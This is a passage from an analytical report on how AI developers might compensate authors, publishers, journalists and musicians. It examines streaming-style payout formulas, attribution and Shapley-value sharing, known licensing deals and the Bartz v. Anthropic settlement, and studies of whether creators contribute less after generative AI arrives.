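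Kühne Logistics University's *Is music streaming fairly compensated?* presents a German study that found user-centric payment could be fairer, because people would no longer pay for music they don't play. That is compatible with the French results, since a fairer split can still leave most artists with almost the same income. The cost of switching is uncertain. Deezer told the French researchers that four engineers working part-time could make the switch in six months, while Spotify expected its operating costs to rise by 2% to 3%.

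### Minimums and artist-centric rules

Services have instead adjusted the pro rata formula. Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. A track with 999 streams would lose less than £4 under this rule, based on a label receiving about 0.38p a stream. That rate is implied by the Competition and Markets Authority's estimate that 12 million UK streams earn a major-label artist about £12,000.

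Deezer's "artist-centric" rules also favour established artists. According to iMusician's *Deezer and Sacem introduce artist centric payment model in France*, a stream counts double if the artist has more than 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners. Streams also get a boost if the listener searched for the music, and a stream with both boosts counts four times. No user can add more than 1,000 streams a month to the calculation.

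Artist-centric payment is meant to raise the pay of professional artists, but Moreau and colleagues found that it doesn't do so significantly. Professionals gain little because they already have most of the streams. Suppose the artists who qualify for double counting have 98% of streams, the share held by the top 10% of UK artists. Doubling their streams raises their share of the pool from 98% to 99%, so they gain about 1%. The share of the smallest artists, who don't qualify, falls from 2% to 1%, so they lose half of their income.

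Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, tested five alternative payment systems on data from 160,000 users and found that recent changes by two platforms had moved very little money. They also found that systems built on a clear principle usually did what their designers intended, while attempts to favour a particular group of artists were less successful. An AI fund set up to help "quality journalism" or "professional authors" could have the same problem.

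### Training has no play count

All these formulas require a record of who played what, and training produces no such record. Sag therefore expects that a collecting society for language models would have to divide its money equally. ASCAP's minimum payment to a member is $100 by cheque and $1 by bank transfer. A $1 billion pool could pay $1 each to at most a billion people, far fewer than use the internet. Sag expects that only large copyright owners, most of whom already have deals, would receive anything, and that the society would work more like a tax than a licence.

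A society could also pay by length, which developers know, but the sums would be as small as those for the novel in the Llama 3 example. A book of 130,000 tokens, or a little under 100,000 words, would get $8.67 from a $1 billion pool ($1 billion × 130,000 / 15 trillion). That is enough for ASCAP to pay by bank transfer but not by cheque, and if a publisher took half, the author would get $4.33. Anyone with less than about 11,000 words in the corpus would earn under a dollar.

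| Pool | Who shares it | Payment for the book |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Everyone in a 15-trillion-token corpus | $8.67 |
| $11 billion, about what Spotify paid out in 2025 | Everyone in a 15-trillion-token corpus | $95 |
| $1 billion | Only book publishers with 1.1 trillion tokens between them | $118 |

The last row uses the generous estimate of what members of the American publishers' association could supply, which comes from the discussion of Stratton's proposal. Dividing the pool among fewer people raises the author's payment more than making the pool eleven times larger, but it requires a rule that excludes most of the people whose work the developer used.

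Paying by length would also attract the kind of fraud that streaming services face. At this rate a million tokens would earn $67, and a cheap AI model can write that many for a few dollars. People would have a reason to fill the web with generated text in the hope of getting it into a training corpus.

Sag overlooks another option, dividing the money according to what people read. Britain already pays authors for library loans by counting loans in a sample of libraries. An AI fund could similarly use loans, sales or website visits. This would favour authors who are already popular, but they could earn more by writing something new that people wanted to read. Payment for tokens already in a corpus gives no such incentive.

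### Tracing which works shaped an answer

AI training has no equivalent of a play count, and attribution methods are meant to provide one by estimating how much each training document affected a model's output. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the document and compare the results, but repeating this for every document would take far too much computing power. Many methods therefore use the model's internal calculations to estimate how the output would have changed if a document had counted for slightly more or less in training.

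In 2024, Google researchers applied a method for tracing a model's predictions to its training documents to a model with eight billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens, about one-hundredth the size of Llama 3's. Of the methods they compared, it was the best at finding documents that had influenced the predictions. But a keyword search was better at finding documents that stated the fact in the answer. The influential documents and those stating the fact overlapped more as the models grew.

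This partly answers Sag, who wrote that no reliable method exists, but it raises the question of whom to pay. If a chatbot correctly names the architect of a building, thousands of pages that mention the architect in passing may have influenced its answer more than the work of the historian who established the fact. Payments based on influence, even if it were measured perfectly, would still give the historian very little.

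Tracing may be easier in music, because a generated track can resemble particular songs, and STIM's Swedish licence already requires tracing software. A collecting society would still need to test the software against models trained with and without particular songs before using it to divide money.

### Sharing by Shapley value

The Shapley value, proposed by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, is a way to divide a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. These shares always add up to the whole gain, unlike the marginal values of single works.

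Suppose newspapers A and B carry the same reports, and a medical journal, C, covers something else. A model trained on A, on B or on both is worth 60. Adding C raises the value by 40, so a model trained on all three is worth 100.

| | Value lost if only this source is removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper A | 0 | 30 |
| Newspaper B | 0 | 30 |
| Journal C | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 100 |

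If each newspaper is credited only with the loss from removing it alone, neither gets anything, although the model would lose 60 if both were removed. The Shapley value gives each 30, because each is equally likely to be added first and so to contribute the full 60.

But the Shapley value also rewards copying. If the owner of B republishes the same reports on a second site, D, then A, B and D get 20 each. The owner of B receives 40 instead of 30, and A loses 10. Copying text on the web costs almost nothing, and AI tools can reword it enough to hide its source. A society would have to work out who published first, or it would encourage imitation at the expense of original reporting. Farboodi and colleagues' intermediary would face the same problem.

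Doing the calculation exactly would also be expensive. With 20 owners there are more than a million possible combinations of sources, and each needs its own model. At $100 million a model, less than GPT-4 cost, the total would exceed $100 trillion. In practice a society would estimate the values from a sample, or treat large groups of owners as one.

Estimating Shapley values now takes far less computing in experiments. In 2024 a team from Princeton and other universities published a way to do it during a single training run, and the fastest version added almost nothing to the running time. They tested it on models much smaller than commercial ones. The method is approximate and scores documents by how much they improve the model's results on a chosen set of test material. A novel would earn almost nothing if that material were computer code, but it might earn a lot if the material were stories.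 Someone would still have to choose the test material, and for now only the developer has the data and the model needed to calculate the scores.

Measuring each work's influence on a model more accurately would not make the pool bigger. If influence were as concentrated as UK music streaming, the top 1% of works would share about 79% of the money. In a $1 billion pool, a 130,000-token book in that group would earn about $685 on average, and a book of the same length outside it would earn about $1.84. A few authors would get a worthwhile payment, but most would earn less than if the society paid by length.

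### Pools for retrieval

Streaming's formulas could work for retrieval, where the developer can log every page its product fetches. The choice between pro rata and user-centric payouts may matter more there than in music. A person might ask a chatbot ten questions in a month, while a company's AI agents fetch thousands of pages for a single research project. If both paid the same subscription into a pro rata pool, nearly all the money would go to the pages the agents fetched, and a local newspaper whose readers asked an occasional question would earn almost nothing. A user-centric payout would give that newspaper a share of each of those readers' subscriptions. It would also make it unprofitable for publishers to send agents to fetch their own pages.

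## What AI licensing deals have paid, and to whom

Most of the money from AI licensing so far has come through private contracts for fixed sums, and payment based on use is still rare. The parties seldom publish the terms. Some figures come from company accounts or a court, and others from journalists who spoke to people with knowledge of a contract. For several recent deals, nobody has published a figure.

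The table lists these separately. Its last column shows whether each deal paid the people who made the work, and mostly follows *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026).

| Seller and buyer | Sum | Who gave the figure | Use | What reached the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years, partly in OpenAI credits | Journalists | Retrieval, probably also training | No known share for journalists |
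| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Journalists | Meta's AI products | Not known |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Journalists | Training and search | Nothing |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Journalists | Training and retrieval | No known share for journalists |
| Le Monde with OpenAI and Perplexity | Not published | – | Training and retrieval | 25% of the income, to journalists |
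| HarperCollins and Microsoft | $5,000 a book | Authors' organisation | Training | $2,500 a book |
| Taylor & Francis and Microsoft | About $10 million | Company | Probably training | Unclear |
| Wiley with several AI firms | $23 million | Company | Training and retrieval | No known share for authors |
| Shutterstock with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Apple | $25–30 million a deal | Journalists | Training | A share, through its Contributor Fund |
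| SourceAudio with ElevenLabs and Music.AI | $10 million over several years | Journalists | Training | A share of unknown size |
| Associated Press and Anthropic | Not published | – | Retrieval | Not known |
| Condé Nast and Meta | Not published | – | Not stated | Not known |
| Authors and publishers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* | $1.5 billion | Court | Compensation for pirated copies | About $3,100 a claimed book, shared by author and publisher |

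Reddit confirmed in its 2024 share-offering documents that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years.

The sums are small next to the largest sellers' other revenue. News Corp had revenue of $2.28 billion and net income of $215 million in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). If OpenAI and Meta each paid it $50 million a year, that would be $25 million a quarter, or about 1% of revenue. But selling an existing archive again costs almost nothing, so most of the money is profit, or "gravy", as Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who now hosts a media podcast, calls it.

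Le Monde's journalists receive a quarter of its AI income because their unions were strong enough to negotiate it. French law also entitles journalists to a share of what platforms pay for press rights. Under the other news deals in the table, any payment to journalists depends on the publisher's discretion and their employment contracts.

### What one work fetches

Some sellers charge by the item, which makes it possible to work out what an individual might earn. The prices below, except the one for a news article, come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

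| Item | Price | Example | Income before the seller's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction book | $5,000 | One book | $5,000 |
| Unpublished video | $1–4 a minute | 100 hours | $6,000–24,000 |
| Independent music track | €0.30–2 | 100 tracks | €30–200 |
| Stock image | 2–4 cents | 5,000 images | $100–200 |
| Scraped news article | 0.25 cents | 10,000 articles | $25 |

Developers pay well for unpublished video because they can't scrape it. Microsoft's price of $5,000 per HarperCollins book is harder to explain, since one book adds almost nothing to a general model. That price is nearly 600 times what the same book would earn from a $1 billion pool divided among works by length. Microsoft was probably paying for particular books and for clear permission, since HarperCollins offered selected non-fiction titles and let each author refuse.

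In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian site Man of Many, expects a mid-sized independent publisher to earn "low hundreds of thousands a year at best" from AI licensing. He notes that the data company Bright Data sells 100,000 scraped news records for $250, and thinks every negotiation over an archive starts from this floor. At that price, Man of Many's 10,000 articles are worth $25, though they cost millions of dollars to produce.

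Bright Data's price covers copies of articles but not the right to use them, so it sets the price floor only while developers can lawfully train without permission. If courts required a licence, developers could no longer buy scraped copies instead of paying the publisher, though they could still train without that publisher's articles.

### Two counts of the deals

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly disclosed deals, drawn from announcements, company filings and existing lists. For each deal, it records the type of content, the buyer, any published sum, and any mention of a share for the "generators", the people who produce the data.

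- **Sums.** They found no published sum for 57 of the 73 deals. Fifteen of the others added up to $677.3 million, taking the lower end wherever sources gave a range.
- **Buyers.** OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in six and Perplexity in three, which together make up 45% of the total.
- **Makers.** Only six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the makers, and only one of those came with a figure, $2,500.

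The evidence doesn't establish Jia and colleagues' conclusion that payments to makers round to zero. They compare $2,500, which appears to be one author's half of the HarperCollins price for one book, with $677.3 million, the total from fifteen contracts. Nobody knows what the other five deals with a revenue share paid. Jia and colleagues also write that Reddit had already earned $203 million by early 2024, but that was the value of contracts that still had years to run.

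Jia and colleagues' more reliable finding is that 67 of the 73 deals included no mention of a share for makers. Some makers may still have been paid, since an academic author whose publishing contract includes licensing royalties could receive unannounced payments. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their list leans towards large, English-language and American deals and omits confidential ones.

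Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that seven paid the original creators. They describe the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries, but their table gives a plain "no" for creator payment in just nine of those. The other eight are marked unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. The 24 also include Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, Salesforce's takeover of the software company Informatica, and some free public datasets. Without those three entries, seven of 21 deals paid creators.

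The two studies report different shares, 8% and 29%, partly because Jia and colleagues looked for revenue sharing, while Oderinwale and Kazlauskas counted any payment to the maker, including wages for work made to order. Oala works for Brickroad, a data-trading company, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work for Open Data Labs, which develops ways for people to sell their own data. All three therefore have a professional interest in showing that present deals leave makers out.

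Whether a deal pays the people who made the work seems to depend heavily on how it is priced. In Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table, four of the five deals priced purely by the item paid the makers, and the exception was Freepik's sale of stock images. Deals for a whole archive or feed mostly didn't. When the price is per book or per minute of video, the seller can see how much each person's work brought in, while a publisher that receives a flat fee for an archive has to decide whether to divide it at all. Shutterstock falls in between, selling large collections for a lump sum and then using its Contributor Fund to pay photographers according to how much of their work the collections contain. Neither study reports how much of the income goes into the fund.

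Both studies understate the size of the market because most contracts are confidential. Purcell cites an estimate of roughly $3 billion for about fifty publisher deals since 2023, more than four times Jia and colleagues' total. Purcell says the money went overwhelmingly to a few dozen global brands.

### The *Bartz* settlement

The largest known payment to authors is Anthropic's $1.5 billion lawsuit settlement, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved on 20 July 2026. It covers books that the company downloaded from two pirate libraries. The sum is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found for licences.

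According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 works, and owners had claimed 440,490 of them by April. The lawyers receive about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they requested in fees, and administration takes about $15 million. If every claim is valid, these deductions leave roughly $3,140 per claimed work, before some smaller expenses.

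The owners of each work then divide its payment. For most books outside education, they can choose a default split of half each for author and publisher, which would give the author about $1,570. Otherwise the publishing contract sets the split. A court-appointed official settles disputes.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, many of them duplicates. To qualify for payment, a work needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Many self-published and foreign authors never register their work, so they got nothing, though they keep the right to sue.

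The settlement gives Anthropic no licence. Copyright owners give up claims over past copying, up to 25 August 2025, but not claims over the model's output or anything Anthropic does later. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that Anthropic told the court none of these files had been in the training data for its commercial models. The $3,000 paid per book is therefore a poor guide to the price of a training licence. It is four times the legal minimum damages for infringement, and it reflects the risk both sides faced at trial.

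Licensing the same books in advance could have cost more. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, the 482,460 works would have cost $2.4 billion, although a developer buying that many would have expected a discount. Buying and scanning second-hand copies, which Judge Alsup had ruled lawful, would have cost far less than either.

Authors may have to wait for their money. Anthropic's last instalment is due in September 2027, according to the AI Law Wiki, and the Authors Guild said in July 2026 that nobody had yet set a date for the first payouts.

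### From training to retrieval

The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes Kelly's log of 99 licensing deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Kelly now estimates that only 40% to 50% of deals emphasize training, as payments for using content in AI answers catch up.

These figures probably exaggerate the change, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. But the direction is plausible, because developers have already copied most of the public archive and still need new reporting to answer questions about current events. Kelly doesn't think demand for training data is over, since people record more of the world every year.

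Anthropic's contract with the Associated Press is an example of the newer kind. They signed it just before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and Claude then answered questions with current polling data credited to the agency. Ehsan, citing an Adweek report based on two unnamed sources, describes it as Anthropic's first payment to a digital news publisher. Until then, the company had maintained that fair use covered its use of publishers' work. Polling figures are facts, so Anthropic was mainly paying for fast and reliable access. The agency would have gathered the data anyway for its other customers.

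Some buyers now pay according to use. Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror, signed a usage-based contract with Amazon in 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*). People Inc., the American magazine group, charges Microsoft per use but has what one of its executives calls an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal" with Meta. Its "licensing and other" revenue, to which Meta and Apple News contributed significantly, was $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026.

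That figure appears in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). The article's account of the Meta deal comes from two unnamed people, who said that Condé Nast's departing chief executive had told staff about a multi-year contract. They did not say how much it was worth. A publishing consultant quoted in the article thinks Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. Kelly sees the same link to sales in Yelp's contract with OpenAI, which adds a button to ChatGPT's answers for requesting a quote from a business. If payment increasingly depends on purchases, product reviews could earn more than investigative reporting.

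Google is testing a different method, paying publishers each month when their pages "significantly" contribute to its AI answers, according to *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). Publishers see a monthly sum on a dashboard but no explanation of how Google calculated it, so they can't check it. Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme has appealed more to small and mid-sized ones than to large ones. It could reach people whom private contracts leave out, but Google alone decides what counts as a contribution.

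### Yahoo's collective licence and SPUR

In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit that began as the RSL Collective. The collective says it represents more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms (Schwartz, 2026, *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*). The licence covers Yahoo Scout, an AI service that answers questions using web sources.

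Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays the collective a blanket fee linked to revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, wouldn't disclose the amount but said the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows. That should make the licence affordable for a new company, although Digiday reported before the launch that the fee would probably include minimum payments. The collective also planned to take a cut of royalties to cover its costs.

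The collective divides the money according to how an answer uses a page and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), in a Nieman Lab note on the same article, quotes an example in which checking a fact against a publisher's work might earn less than displaying detailed election results with a credit to the Associated Press. The rule departs from streaming's pro rata formula, but it rewards visibility more than importance. If a chatbot checks a fact against the story of the local reporter who uncovered it but displays another outlet's summary, the reporter could earn less than that outlet.

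The money goes to publishers, so a blogger who owns a site would be paid directly. A staff writer's share would depend on the employer's policy, as it does under the private deals.

Yahoo, the collective's first customer, was unusually willing to sign. It publishes news itself, and in 2025 it was one of the companies backing the technical standard on which the collective is built (Engadget, *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*). Its licence is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would join. The licence also does not cover training the model behind Scout, Yahoo's AI answer engine, because Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude (Axios, *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout*, 2026), so a publisher could earn money when Scout quotes an article but nothing for Claude's training on it.

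In a much more ambitious forecast published on the day of the launch, Mather Economics, a consultancy for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring in 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. For the developer with sales of $68 billion in the earlier example, that would be $10 billion to $24 billion a year. The lower figure is close to Spotify's entire payout for 2025, and American rate courts have set royalties for songs at only a few per cent of revenue, so the estimate is better read as an opening position in negotiations.

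Large news publishers have also begun to cooperate through SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched it in February 2026. More than 40 other members, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist, had joined by October, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026).

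SPUR wants common standards and fair payment terms for AI licences, and each member publisher still sells its own work. Selling separately is less risky under competition law than setting a joint price, but it gives the group less bargaining power. Its members' interests also differ: The Associated Press sells to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while The New York Times is suing OpenAI. A developer can keep signing separate contracts with the members it needs most.

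### AI music and the return of the streaming bargain

AI licensing resembles streaming most closely in the music industry, because start-ups need the major labels' catalogues to offer the styles and voices that listeners know. Universal and Warner, two of the three major record groups, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno a month later. The companies announced plans for licensed services but did not publish the sums or the artists' share. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Universal and Warner licences to AI music start-ups, including Suno, under 2024, which looks like an error because the labels were suing Suno that year. They mark the payment to artists as unclear.

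Universal and Udio promised that artists could choose whether to take part, and that participants would earn money both from training and from what users generate. Warner and Suno promised artists and songwriters control over whether new AI music uses their names, voices, likenesses and compositions.

The promise from Warner and Suno doesn't clearly cover training on existing recordings, which the label usually owns. *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), an article by the American law firm Venable, separates permission to train a model from permission to use its output and from rules on whether users may ask for a particular artist's voice. A singer could refuse to let an AI service imitate her voice while her label licensed her recordings for training.

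How much artists earn will also depend on old contracts. If a label received $10 million for AI training and treated it as ordinary royalty income, it would credit its artists with $2.63 million at the majors' average UK rate, and part of that would go towards unrecovered advances. A lump-sum settlement raises the same problem as Spotify's advances to Sony, because it may not be tied to any particular recording.

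Artists could also lose streaming income if users can download AI tracks and upload them to Spotify, where those tracks would compete for the same pro rata royalty pool as the artists' own recordings. Venable describes "walled gardens", services that keep generated music inside the app, as one way to control this. But professional users often want files they can edit and sell, so AI music companies will be under pressure to allow downloads.

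## Does licence money lead people to make more

Most AI licensing deals so far pay a fixed sum for an archive and often for access to new material during the contract. Whether that money leads to more new work depends on what the owner would lose by making less.

Suppose a newspaper article costs $1,000 to report and edit. AI answers have taken some of the newspaper's traffic, so each new article now earns only $700 from readers and loses $300. The newspaper publishes 1,000 articles a year, and a developer offers it one of the licences below.

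| Licence | Profit from publishing 1,000 new articles | Profit from publishing none |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$300,000 | $0 |
| Flat fee of $400,000 a year for the archive | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| $300 per new article | $0 | $0 |
| $350 per new article | $50,000 | $0 |

The flat fee more than covers the newspaper's losses, but the newspaper would be $300,000 better off taking the fee and publishing nothing new. If the developer instead paid $300 per article, the newspaper would do equally well whether or not it published, and any higher rate would give it a reason to publish. At $350 per article, the developer would also spend less than it would on the flat fee.

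Real owners don't always follow this logic. A non-profit newsroom that only needs to break even could use the $400,000 to cover the losses on 1,333 articles. A flat fee can also keep open a paper that would otherwise run out of cash, and the prospect of renewal can tie part of the fee to new work.

Payment per article, like an equal payout from Peukert's royalty pool, would also subsidise work that would be profitable without it. If 900 of the 1,000 articles would have made a profit anyway, paying $300 for all 1,000 costs $300,000 and makes only 100 more articles profitable, at $3,000 each.

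### Three reasons to make less

People may produce less work after AI arrives because they lose their audience to chatbots and search summaries, because they withdraw in protest when a company trains on their work, or because the pay no longer covers their costs. A licence fee directly affects only pay. It can replace the income lost with the audience, but not the audience itself, which matters to people who publish for recognition. Someone who objects to AI training may refuse the money.

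Most studies of creators since 2022 measure lost audience or withdrawal, which should be separated from the effect of payment on how much people make. People often cite these studies as evidence that payment would bring the missing work back.

### Photographers who withdrew

The clearest evidence of contributors withdrawing comes from Unsplash, a free photo site. In summer 2020 Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 images for training commercial AI without paying the photographers. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), Peukert and four colleagues compared 8,298 photographers in the dataset with 3,754 who were eligible but left out. The two groups had behaved alike before the release. Afterwards, those in the dataset uploaded 37% to 40% fewer new pictures than the others.

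Lost audience can't explain much of that gap, because image generators didn't reach the general public until 2022 and then competed with both groups. The gap did widen after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out and more people heard about generative AI, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from one co-author's business school.

It is harder to tell whether the photographers were angry or worried about money, because nobody asked them. Professionals reacted more strongly than casual contributors, which suggests that income mattered. Photographers in the dataset were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a service that pays contributors and bars AI training on their pictures. But we can't tell from this whether they wanted the pay or the ban on training. A service that paid photographers and allowed training would be a better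 test.

The photographers' activity on Instagram didn't change significantly. Peukert and colleagues take this as a sign that the photographers hadn't moved their pictures there. It also suggests that they hadn't given up photography, so some of the missing uploads may be pictures that exist but can't be downloaded for free. An AI developer loses the same data either way, but the loss to the supply of human work would be smaller than the drop in uploads.

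Peukert's paper for the European Parliament puts the fall at roughly 20%, and its model uses 21.4%. If the fall were 40%, the model's estimate of welfare under a free exception would drop from $79.8 billion a year to about $61 billion. That would make the case for a statutory licence much stronger, but only if licence money brought the photographers back.

Peukert also reviews three other studies of image sites. The falls they found are of similar size to his 20%, but the causes differ:

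- **Lin (2024)** found a 21% fall in new content on a platform that had trained AI on its contributors' work, while output on a comparison platform held steady. This is close to the Unsplash result.
- **Huang and colleagues (2023)** found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a competitor that banned it. Some contributors may have changed sites, so the total loss was probably smaller than the loss on the first platform.
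- **Goldberg and Lam (2025)** found that the number of images made without AI fell by about 20% after a site began to accept AI-generated ones. Competition drove out mainly the weaker human creators, while variety, quality and sales rose for the site as a whole.

Only the last of these is clearly about lost customers, and a licence fee could do little about it unless the fee depended on new pictures.

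### Questions that nobody asks any more

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another for free, has fallen by more than 99% since its peak in March 2014. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from the site's public database. Programmers asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026. The monthly count fell by 47% in the nearly nine years before ChatGPT's launch and by 84% in the two years after it.

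Posting on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how much of the later decline AI caused. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT then did badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. Weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000, a fall that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate.

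In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the months around ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, and daily visits fell by about a million, or 12%, relative to a level estimated from traffic to other large websites. They found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, and suggest that people go there for company as well as answers.

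Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, strengthen the Reddit finding and question the method behind some of the others. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts rose slightly faster in the advice communities, but not by enough to hide a fall as large as others have reported for Reddit.

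Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. It often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. They argue that this drift could account for the earlier estimates. That is a fair concern about a fall of 10% or 20% on Reddit, but it is much less convincing for Stack Overflow, where questions have fallen by 99% since November 2022 and where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did compare the site with others over the same months.

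#### Who stopped contributing

Researchers disagree about who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users stopped asking questions first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted answers as well as questions and found similar declines in posting among novices and experts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that high-reputation users withdrew at an increasing rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). All three findings could be right, because beginners ask many of the questions and experts have less reason to visit once there is little to answer.

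The mix of questions has also changed. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of questions by difficulty and found that the share of advanced ones more than tripled in three years. They conclude that easy knowledge erodes first while complex knowledge persists. But these are shares of a total that was collapsing. If their sample, which centres on the programming language Python, is typical of the site, KIberblick's monthly totals give rough numbers:

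| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years later | Questions in November 2022 | Questions in December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 36,500 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 16,400 | 2,240 | −86% |

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, a theoretical paper by the economist Joshua Gans, predicts that AI will push people towards harder contributions and raise overall quality. Questions have shifted towards harder ones, since advanced questions declined less steeply than basic ones, but the number of advanced questions still fell by more than four-fifths.

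#### A licence that pays for the stock

Stack Overflow is a real case of the archive fee in the newspaper example. The company signed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, and a banner on its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) still offers AI developers "decades of verified, technical knowledge". According to Techzine, its owners have reported growing revenue while questions fell. When a new round of articles predicted the site's death in October 2026, a senior executive replied that the knowledge hadn't disappeared and people had only changed how they reach it (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That is true of the archive, but it doesn't address the fall in new questions.

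The case shows that a site can earn money from its existing answers while new contributions dwindle. Burtch and colleagues warned in 2024 that falling contributions could undermine long-term licensing deals. The case can't show that licence money fails to produce new work, because the people who write the answers don't receive any of it.

Paying the volunteers might not help much either. A programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot in seconds has no reason to post the question, whatever the site pays for answers. In the company's surveys, the share of software developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. An AI developer that wanted new answers could pay for them directly. At September's rate of new questions, paying $100 per question would cost about $1.2 million a year, although the offer would also attract many people without real questions.

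### Readers who no longer click

For publishers, the main worry is search. Agarwal and Sen tested Google's AI Overviews in a randomised field experiment, *The impact of Google AI Overviews on publisher traffic and user experience* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that in this experiment the summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without any click by 33%. Users were no more satisfied. Because the experiment randomised who saw the summaries, differences between users or existing trends can't explain the drop in clicks. Another 2026 experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, reached the same two conclusions, according to its title in the reference list of *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026).

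A fall of this size would be enough to cause the loss in the newspaper example. An article that earned $1,130 entirely from people who clicked on search results would earn about $700 if it lost 38% of them. Most publishers will lose a smaller share of their revenue, since summaries appear for only some searches and many readers go straight to the site.

Studies of whole websites have less consistent results. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate that Google's AI Overviews would reduce visits from search to the English Wikipedia by about 1.2 billion a year if the effect lasted. Peukert, however, cites an early study by Duch-Brown and colleagues (2025) that compared news sites in the United States with those in the EU, where Google had not yet introduced the summaries. It found that overall traffic to the American sites stayed stable.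 Reddit may have gained. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research that found 12% more comments in communities that Google's summaries could draw on, but no detectable change in posts.

None of these studies counts what the publishers went on to produce. A newspaper that loses income from readers may cut reporting, but it may also raise its subscription price or cover different subjects. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, so it would lose little revenue directly, but fewer visitors might become editors, and a licence fee wouldn't replace those editors.

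News publishers can also withdraw by blocking the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, but this may shrink the audience they are trying to protect. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that publishers who blocked them lost total traffic over the next six weeks compared with those who didn't. They think the most likely reason is that AI products then mentioned these publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The finding is weak evidence about the supply of new work, because blocking keeps articles out of AI products without necessarily reducing how many are written.

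### When creators' pay changed before AI

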